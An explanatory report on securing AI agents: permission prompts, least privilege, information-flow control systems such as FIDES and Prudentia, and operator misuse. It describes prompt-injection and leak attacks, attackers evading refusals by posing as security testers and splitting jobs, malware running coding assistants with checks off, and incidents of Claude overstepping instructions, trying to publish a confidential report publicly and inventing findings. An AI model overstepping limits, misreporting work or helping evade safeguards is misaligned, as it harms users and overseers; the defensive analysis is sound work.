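Many users respond to frequent permission prompts by turning them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that in June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

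Refusing a request may not prevent the outcome either, because the agent may find another way to reach it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, asks what "deny" means in that case. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. If a user refuses the first upload because the report is confidential, the harness needs to apply that reason to other uploads too.

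Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, but they suggest that people at least read the plans. But a plan can't show what a hostile web page will later lead the agent to do, so the harness would still have to keep the agent within the plan.

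Anthropic uses a model to do most of the checking in Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so hostile text in a document can't reach it directly. In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It also stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing.

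The classifier does worse on subtler cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. Usually it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This seems right, but people will keep paying attention only if they see few enough of these requests.

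### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

The main objection to least privilege is that nobody knows what an open-ended task will require. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has only a request in ordinary language, which can change. Their example is a browser agent that must comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. It needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, and by then the context may already contain hostile text. Clearing the context would be safer, but the agent would lose its earlier work.

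The invoice task is even less predictable. When the employee made her request, she didn't know that the supplier's bank account would be new, or that the assistant would need to look at the supplier's website.

Asking users to set the rules themselves may not solve this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on those a model had flagged. A third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

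Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed everything and 54% for the group that relied on the model's flags. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the study gives little reason to expect ordinary users to write strict rules in advance.

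Progent addresses the objection by starting with a narrow set of permissions and expanding it when necessary. This worked well on AgentDojo, but Shi and colleagues note that many of its tasks have clearly defined goals. A vaguer task would probably need more expansions, and the evidence on approval suggests that users would accept too many.

A better reply is that a firm can remove permissions that no version of a task would need, even if it doesn't know exactly what the task does need. Handling an invoice never requires the assistant to delete the mailbox or forward all incoming mail to an outside address. Routine work in PocketOS's test environment didn't require permission to delete the live data. An administrator can write these limits once, as permanent rules, without relying on the user to make the right decision during the task.

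This leaves powerful actions that the agent needs only occasionally, such as making payments or publishing documents. If the harness asks for approval only in these cases, people may read the requests more carefully. Where possible, the firm should also make the actions reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives a customer time to notice a mistake, whether or not anyone approved it. A delay before sending mail could help in the same way, but the firm can't take back a confidential contract once a stranger has received it.

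Least privilege offers much less protection when the task is very broad. If the employee asks the assistant to look after her inbox while she is on holiday, it may need to read almost any message and write to almost anyone. The firm could limit the assistant to sorting messages and drafting replies for her to send when she returns, but then her correspondents would have to wait.

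## Information-flow control

Information-flow control can allow or block a message according to the data that influenced it, whereas a permission rule can settle only whether the office assistant may send mail to a given recipient, such as the accounts department. The harness labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, carries the labels along as the assistant combines data, and checks them before the assistant acts. The harness could then send a message that rests only on the employee's request and the firm's own records, and stop an identical message that a stranger's email had influenced.

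### Labels and how they combine

The mathematics dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described a lattice model of secure information flow. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, the least restrictive label at or above both. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels.

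*SPA* (2026) distinguishes two uses of labels in agents. Confidentiality labels limit where data may go. In the simplest version, public ⊑ secret, so a document that combines public and secret text is secret. Integrity labels limit what data may influence. Here trusted ⊑ untrusted, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

A label can also be the set of people allowed to read a document, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). When a text draws on two documents, the join of their labels is the intersection of the two sets, because only someone allowed to read both documents may read the text.

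### One invoice with labels

Suppose the firm lets the employee and the accounts department read purchase orders. Those two and the supplier may read the supplier's emails. The context's label changes as the assistant works:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes her request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| The mailbox search returns the supplier's email and invoice | Untrusted; employee, accounts, supplier | Untrusted; employee, accounts, supplier |
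| The assistant opens the purchase order | Trusted; employee, accounts | Untrusted; employee, accounts |
| The assistant writes a message to accounts | Untrusted; employee, accounts | Unchanged |

The message gets the label of the whole context because the harness can't tell which parts the model used.

Before sending the message, the harness checks the label against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential tool call only if both the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read the data. The message to accounts satisfies the permitted-flow rule but breaks the trusted-action rule. Even a reply of "thank you" to the supplier would break both rules, because the context now includes a purchase order that the supplier may not read.

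The firm still has to choose which rule applies to which tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool that sends data out satisfy either rule. That is reasonable for most office mail, since the data can then reach only people who are allowed to read it. But in the running example, the accounting software accepts approvals by email, so a message that passes the permitted-flow rule could still approve a payment to a fraudster. The firm would have to know that its software works this way and apply the trusted-action rule to mail for the accounts department.

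### Six patterns for agents that read untrusted text

A developer can also restrict an agent without labels, by deciding in advance what it may do once it has read untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises six design patterns for doing this from a paper of the same name. All six aim to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action.

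| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses an action but never sees the result | Nothing, because no tool result reaches the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The content of a message, but not its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A separate subagent reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
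| Dual model | A model with tools never reads untrusted text; a model without tools reads it | The text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that sets out the tool calls and how data passes between them | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes text from the context when the agent no longer needs it | Steps that come before the removal |

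Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. The model with tools, which he calls privileged, directs the work, and the other model is quarantined. As in Prompt Flow Integrity, the harness stores the quarantined model's output and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as "variable 1". The privileged model can ask the harness to show variable 1 to the user without reading it. The code-then-execute pattern comes from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that builds on this idea and can track untrusted data through the whole program.

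The patterns work by giving up some tasks. In one of the paper's examples, map-reduce can find this month's invoices and send them to accounts because each subagent only has to return whether its file is relevant. The employee's request to "deal with" an invoice fits less well, because a plan made before the assistant opens the invoice can't allow for a new bank account unless the plan already includes a check for one.

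Labels allow finer decisions than a fixed pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the dual-model pattern as a special case of information-flow control. The pattern bans the quarantined model from using any tools, but with a label check, a model that has read untrusted text could still use tools that are harmless in that situation. For example, a research subagent could fetch a second public page.

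### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed, combines labels with the dual-model pattern. Its main component is a planner, which is ordinary software in the harness that decides after each message whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. FIDES could handle the invoice like this:

1. The main model requests a mailbox search. The mail tool labels each field of the result separately, and the planner compares each label with that of the context. It shows the model any field that wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive, perhaps the date on which the mail server received the message. It stores the other fields, such as the body of the email, in variables and shows the model only their names.
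2. The main model asks a quarantined model whether the amount on the invoice matches the purchase order, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no. The software that runs the quarantined model prevents it from writing anything else. The planner stores the answer in a new variable.
3. The main model opens that variable. FIDES includes the type of an answer in its label, ordered by how much information it can carry: yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text. A policy can therefore allow consequential actions after the model has read an untrusted yes or no, which carries only one bit of information.
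4. The quarantined model copies the account number into another variable, which the main model doesn't open.
5. The main model calls the mail tool with the accounts department as the recipient and the account-number variable in the body. The planner fills in the number and checks the labels. The policy can insist on a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body.

FIDES improves on the original dual-model pattern partly by choosing what to hide. The main model can also open a variable that contains free text, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and the planner then blocks later calls that need a trusted decision.

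A hostile email can't make this assistant open contracts or write to a stranger, but it can still supply a false account number, which would pass through step 4 like any other. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 test tasks of this kind, in which the attacker replaces the correct value with one that fits the required format. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well. The firm would then need to get the account number from a trusted source instead of the email.

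### What Costa and colleagues proved

The proof concerns a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the firm's stored data, *d₁* and *d₂*, have the same public data but may differ in their secret data. Starting from *d₁*, the agent makes a series of tool calls whose combined effect on the stored data is *g*. Explicit secrecy requires that *g*(*d₁*) and *g*(*d₂*) also have the same public data. So for any given series of calls, the agent can't copy secret data to a public place.

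The property doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which calls the agent makes. If the assistant writes to the supplier only when a secret budget is large enough, the supplier learns something about the budget from whether a message arrives. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because the planner would have to block nearly every tool that can write public data once the agent had used a tool that may read secrets. The proof also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages, so the covert channels that Lampson described in 1973 remain.

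The trusted-action rule doesn't depend on this proof, because software checks the label before every call and no wording in an email can make the planner skip the check. But both guarantees assume that the tools do what they claim to do and that the labels are correct. FIDES would not have stopped postmark-mcp, the altered mail server that added a recipient after the model had made the call.

### Security and completed tasks

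Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either agent.

These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks. The policy had blocked the call in some of these cases and allowed the action in others. Costa and colleagues also excluded attacks that altered a text without changing what the agent did or leaking anything confidential. This is a fair definition of what FIDES is meant to prevent, but an excluded attack could still cost a firm money, for example by leading it to pay a false invoice.

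Policy checks also stop legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, but far fewer than the ordinary agent without checks. It did worst on travel, where the policy let many tools run in an untrusted context, so hiding text in variables mostly confused the model. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks to 68% and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks to 16 points.

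Even a better model can't complete every task under FIDES. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same series of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. Sending the latest three emails to a colleague is one example. In a data-dependent task, the agent must read some of the data to determine which tool calls to make. Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the data-dependent banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES is designed to block the resulting transactions.

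Two features of the test limit what it shows about a real office. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A firm has no such list of attacks, so it would have to decide which fields an outsider can influence in every mailbox, folder and database. The researchers also left out the restricted answers of steps 2 and 3 because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so the results don't show how well those answers work.

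### Measuring autonomy by the number of approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that tables like this one make label checks look worse than they are. A firm would rarely let an ordinary agent make payments unsupervised, so the 98.8% for banking depends in practice on a person approving every transaction. They propose counting those approvals.

Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of tool calls in a run *τ* that need a person's approval. One measure is the sum of *v*(*τ*) over the tasks the agent completes. The other, TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with no approvals.

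Prudentia is a successor to FIDES. FIDES doesn't show the model the policy, so the model may break it needlessly, for example by opening a variable it could have passed on unread. Prudentia gives the model the rule for each tool and the context's label. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it plans to make next.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted text, which relabels it as trusted. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential tool call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

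The table gives the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini. The approvals are totals over all completed tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks when approvals were unlimited (75.7% against 73.2%). On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the WASP tasks consist of posting a comment or voting for a post, and an agent can do either without reading untrusted text, so the result is weak evidence of how Prudentia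 would perform on harder tasks like the invoice.

Counting approvals seems a fairer comparison, but no one approved anything in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve legitimate calls and stop those that came from an attack. That assumption looks optimistic given Anthropic's study, in which most testers let a dangerous command through. Fewer interruptions may help, but each mistake would do more harm. If the employee endorses a hostile email, the harness will treat everything in it as trusted and won't request approval again. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work. They also point out that label checks can't replace approvals that guard against the model's own errors, since a model can misread a trusted document.

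### Influence without copying

In ordinary software, an engineer can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a language model may paraphrase a text, translate it, or let it affect a decision without repeating any of it. Suppose an email claims that a new company policy requires the assistant to forward all customer mail to an outside address. If the assistant then forwards a customer's message, that message contains no words from the hostile email, even though the email caused the action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues write in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of 71 works, that a false item in memory can cause an action "while supporting nothing".

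FIDES treats everything the model writes after reading the email as untrusted, whether or not the email influenced it. The alternative is to estimate which inputs influenced the output. This allows more legitimate work, but the estimate can be wrong.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run for links between untrusted sources and sensitive tool calls. It first checks whether the call repeats the source's text or contains text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. A "no" suggests that the source influenced the decision. NeuroTaint also saves its records when the agent writes to memory, so it can connect a note from Monday's session with an email sent on Thursday.

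Cai and colleagues found no benchmark that tested this directly, so they made TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influences a sensitive call in half of the scenarios.

| | Influenced calls found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, with 1 as a perfect score. Most of the texts NeuroTaint missed were ones the agent had paraphrased several times or retrieved from memory much later.

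The comparison is probably unfair to FIDES. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the researchers connected it. In the original design, a tool call that the model writes after reading untrusted text is itself untrusted, so the trusted-action rule would block it. Cai and colleagues nevertheless write that FIDES can't detect a source that changes only the agent's choice of tool. The two systems scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks of unsafe behaviour. The better-supported criticisms are that FIDES can't separate harmful influence from harmless contact, which explains most of its false alarms, and that its labels are lost between sessions unless somebody stores them with the agent's memory.

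NeuroTaint works only after the run has ended, so it would find the fraudulent payment request after the accounts department had received it. It would help the firm investigate an incident or find poisoned notes in the assistant's memory before the next task.

### Leaks without prompt injection

People can also get secrets out of an assistant by asking in the right way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies personal assistants that hold a person's private records and deal with outsiders on their behalf. One existing defence tells the model to check who is asking and get the owner's consent before sharing anything. Earlier attacks on this defence obtained 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items.

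Shim and colleagues tried three new approaches, none of which looks like a request for information. One presents the disclosure as a contribution to a shared document. Another puts the request in one channel and the disclosure in a second. In the third, the assistant corrects a list that mixes true and false entries, and the outsider learns which entries are true because the assistant leaves them unchanged. The three approaches obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items, because the model didn't recognise that the consent rule applied.

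The researchers' own system, FlowSeal, moves the check outside the assistant. Records carry their owner's label, and software intercepts every tool call that would write or send something. If the assistant has read protected records and the recipient isn't authorised, a separate model compares the proposed output with those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". With FlowSeal, the three approaches obtained between 0.5% and 2.3% of the items. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative.

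The separate model can detect a leak by omission, which explicit secrecy doesn't cover, but it is also the design's weak point. Shim and colleagues prove only that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless this model makes a mistake. The assistant completed no harmless tasks when they replaced the model with a rule that blocked every doubtful message. When they let every doubtful message through instead, the shared-document approach obtained 24.9% of the items.

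FlowSeal also made the assistant too cautious. In a further test, where the owner was willing to consent and sharing was appropriate, the assistant shared only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. This was mainly because it asked for consent less often.

### Over-tainting

Since a join can only make a label more restrictive, restrictions tend to accumulate. After an hour of work, the office assistant's context might be labeled untrusted and readable only by the employee, even though most of what the assistant writes draws on neither the untrusted emails nor the confidential files. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in simulated multi-agent systems. The number of agents and how the developer divided tools among them had a large effect, but no arrangement entirely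 prevented the loss of useful work.

One remedy is to find out which messages influenced the model's answer. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies these messages and then has the model generate the answer again using only them. The new answer can safely carry only their labels, because the model did not see the other messages when writing it.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second run. It records the model's attention, meaning how strongly each part of the output drew on each part of the input, and trains a classifier to judge which inputs mattered. In prompts from open-source programs, 12% to 14% of the inputs had not affected the output, so the cautious assumption that every input does was usually right for a single call. In replayed AgentDojo attacks on a small agent, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels at a miss rate of 3.9%. None of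 the 34 attack calls got past a rule like FIDES's.

Sightline lets its user set the highest acceptable miss rate, but that limit holds only if future inputs resemble those used to set it, and attackers have an incentive to write text that doesn't. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had looked strong against a fixed set of examples, and nobody has yet reported testing Sightline against similar attacks. A firm could reasonably use Sightline to reduce false alarms on low-risk actions and keep the cautious labels for payments.

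### Who may relabel data

Most useful systems need a way to loosen a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive data, from endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. The systems described here differ in who or what can loosen a label. In Prudentia, the user endorses data; in FlowSeal, a separate model clears data for release; and in FIDES, a policy written beforehand can accept an answer because it is short.

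*Agent libOS* (2026) sorts decisions to release information by what is released, who may release it, where and when. Each release in its own system works only once and applies to one agent, one recipient and one exact text. If the assistant changed a word after the approval, it would need a new approval.

The person using the assistant isn't always the right one to decide. The employee can reasonably endorse a list of jobs from a colleague, but a contract on the shared drive belongs to the firm, and she may not have the right to send it to a supplier. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. They prefer to ask about each message. That seems right, since a general release would cover messages that nobody has written yet.

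Endorsement can be just as narrow. If an employee phones the supplier on a number the firm already had and confirms the new bank account, she can endorse the variable that holds the account number. The rest of the supplier's email stays untrusted.

### Instructions that belong in untrusted text

Some tasks consist of following instructions from outside, such as a software library's documentation or a supplier's request to quote a new reference number. A strict integrity rule treats these instructions the same way as an attack.

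*AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that uses a language model to look for prompt injection, uses the user's request to judge which instructions are benign. If the task is to read an email from Alice, its rules treat instructions in that email as benign. This would let the office assistant follow the supplier's instructions and ignore a stranger's. It would also let through anything written by a criminal who had taken over the supplier's mailbox, a common method of invoice fraud.

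The design-patterns paper suggests a more cautious way to handle documentation. A quarantined model converts it into a strictly formatted description of the library's functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and the coding agent sees only that description. The agent loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. Willison doubts that even this is safe, because an attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a 30-character name.

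## Deliberate misuse by an agent's operator or an intruder

Suppose a fraudster sets up his own office assistant agent and uses it to cheat a firm. He is the agent's principal, so its limits protect him. The sandbox protects his computer, the labels mark his requests as trusted, and the approval prompts go to him. Good information-flow control would also stop the firm from hijacking his agent with a hostile email.

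None of this helps the firm. It has to rely on its own security, the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the model's provider, which is the company that runs the model and sells access to it.

Unlike an operator, an intruder who takes over somebody else's agent starts within limits the owner has already set. For example, if the agent's token gives access to only one mail conversation, the intruder can use it to access only that conversation. But an intruder who can also change the agent's settings has nearly as much freedom as an operator.

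In other incidents, agents exceeded their tasks unprompted or followed injected instructions. Here the agent mostly does what the person running it wants.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that it does so with "high confidence".

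The operators connected Claude to ordinary security-testing software through MCP servers. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms, because Claude's training would otherwise have led it to refuse. Their system divided each attack into small technical jobs for subagents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the subagent doing it couldn't see the larger purpose. A firm might separate its subagents in the same way to limit the harm a hostile web page could do.

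Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. The human operators chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. This division of work resembles the advice to ask users for fewer, larger approvals, and it kept the operators in control without protecting their targets.

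The estimate is based on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At its peak, the system sent several requests per second, too many for a person to have typed. That is good evidence of automation, but a simple script can also work that quickly, so the speed isn't enough to determine how many of the decisions Claude made. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at a percentage. It reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

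Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

AI CERTs, a training company, writes that some researchers urged caution because of the lack of much independent validation. Their caution seems fair, since Anthropic's report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that another security company could use to look for the same group. Anthropic could read the requests sent to Claude, so its account of what Claude did is probably more reliable than its account of who was responsible.

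### The Nx compromise

Intruders can also use an agent that somebody else has installed. Nx is a tool for building software, with millions of weekly downloads from npm. On August 26, 2025, attackers released versions that contained malware. According to Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity, these versions stayed online for just over five hours and may have exposed thousands of developers. The malware stole cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens for GitHub and npm, and other secrets.

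The Nx malware also looked for coding assistants on the developer's machine: Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Amazon's Q. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* reports that the malware started these assistants with their safety checks switched off and had them search for sensitive files.

The malware used the developer's permission to read files, the assistant's existing login with its provider, and an option that lets the assistant act without asking. The file permission added little, because malware a developer installs can usually read her files already. The assistant added the ability to search an unfamiliar computer for whatever looked valuable. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates this to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools they find on a victim's machine.

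Approval prompts couldn't protect the developer here, because the malware could start the assistant with them turned off. A sandbox around the assistant would have had a similar weakness if the malware could disable it. Installing Nx inside a sandbox with no access to the rest of the disk would have been more useful, because it would have confined the malware itself.

### Reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike the 2025 report, it gives technical traces for several groups. Google also published two cases.

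| Operation | Reported scale | Basis for saying AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
| Extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
| One French-speaking activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 political and related targets | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
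| Criminals planning a mass attack | Google found the software flaw first and may have prevented the attack | Google's inference from the style of the code |
| Automated attacks on French websites | Media, entertainment and education sites targeted | Code and victim data that Google found |

The evidence that an AI model helped with the planned mass attack is indirect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that the attackers' code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google has high confidence that a model helped the attackers, but doesn't believe it was Gemini.

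Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google considers the attacks on French websites the first to run from start to finish without a person. The AI system compared versions of widely used software to find flaws, then wrote and ran attacks. Google describes the hackers as Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian, but it doesn't name a group or state. One file had instructions on where to enter access keys, so a person still had to set the system up.

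In the cases Anthropic describes, people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. A firm therefore shouldn't judge the danger of an attack by how autonomous the agent was.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026. It classifies 25 as run by AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as AI assisting a person. The yearly count rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in 2026, but the database counts published reports, so more attention to AI would also raise it. The database grades 146 cases as confirmed, and a provider's own statement is enough for that grade if evidence such as its usage records backs it. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases.

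Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, and more careful ones may have behaved differently.

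### What each provider can see

To cheat the firm, the fraudster might use one company's model to learn about the firm's suppliers and another's to write a letter about a new bank account. He could sort stolen mail with a third model on his own computer, and use someone else's access key to avoid paying for the online models.

| Party | What it could observe |
|---|---|
| First provider | Questions about suppliers, on a legitimate customer's account |
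| Second provider | A polite business letter |
| Owner of the stolen key | A larger bill than usual |
| The firm | An email, and perhaps an unfamiliar login |

Only the fraudster sees all three models working as parts of one system. A provider that draws the boundary around its own model and the customer's account sees little that looks wrong.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of groups that appeared to divide their operations among several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that one group used ChatGPT to prepare automated phishing that it wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had separately flagged a group that OpenAI had disrupted.

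Sometimes a provider sees only an operation's internal reports. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with its models.

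An account doesn't reliably identify a principal either. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so his requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic says that criminals can sell such keys or use them for free computing and cover. In another case, attackers used prompt injection to steal several providers' keys from an AI vendor's test sandbox. The keys also worked in the vendor's live systems, which is a failure of least privilege.

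Some users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic could not have applied its usual account checks to this customer because the customer had no account with it.

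Still, providers can sometimes see an operation earlier than anyone else. Anthropic may see an influence campaign being planned, while social media companies usually notice it after it has begun to spread. Anthropic disrupted several campaigns before they had built an audience.

### Account checks and usage monitoring

Checking requests one at a time would miss much of the 2025 espionage campaign, because each job looked legitimate. Monitoring works better if the provider connects requests across sessions and accounts. But the provider must then analyse more of its customers' activity, and some of those customers are real security testers whose work can look just like an attack.

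Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and bans those who don't. These checks make fraud harder, but they don't stop someone who uses a verified customer's stolen key. Google describes tools that create accounts automatically and services that pool accounts from several providers, which can hide individual users' patterns of use. Providers can look for the network addresses of such services.

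Bans alone may achieve little against a well-funded opponent. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training its own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Strict safeguards on one model can also push users to another. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model that it thought had weaker ones. The safeguards are still useful if the alternative is less capable. Because users can switch, a provider also has to protect its older models for as long as it offers them.

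Providers can address their divided view of an operation more directly by sharing information. When Anthropic investigated a network of fake dating apps, it passed findings to other developers whose models had done different parts of the work. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers who had studied the network. But some provider has to notice an operation before any of them can share information about it, and no published figure shows how many operations every provider misses.

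### What open-weight models remove

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. When people run one on their own computers, no provider receives their requests or has an account to ban. They can also retrain the model to refuse less. The hackers who attacked French websites combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones, so even a provider that perfectly monitored the use of its own models would have missed the requests sent to the local ones.

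Distillation may widen this gap. Anthropic warns that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. If its developer then releases the weights, nobody can withdraw the copies.

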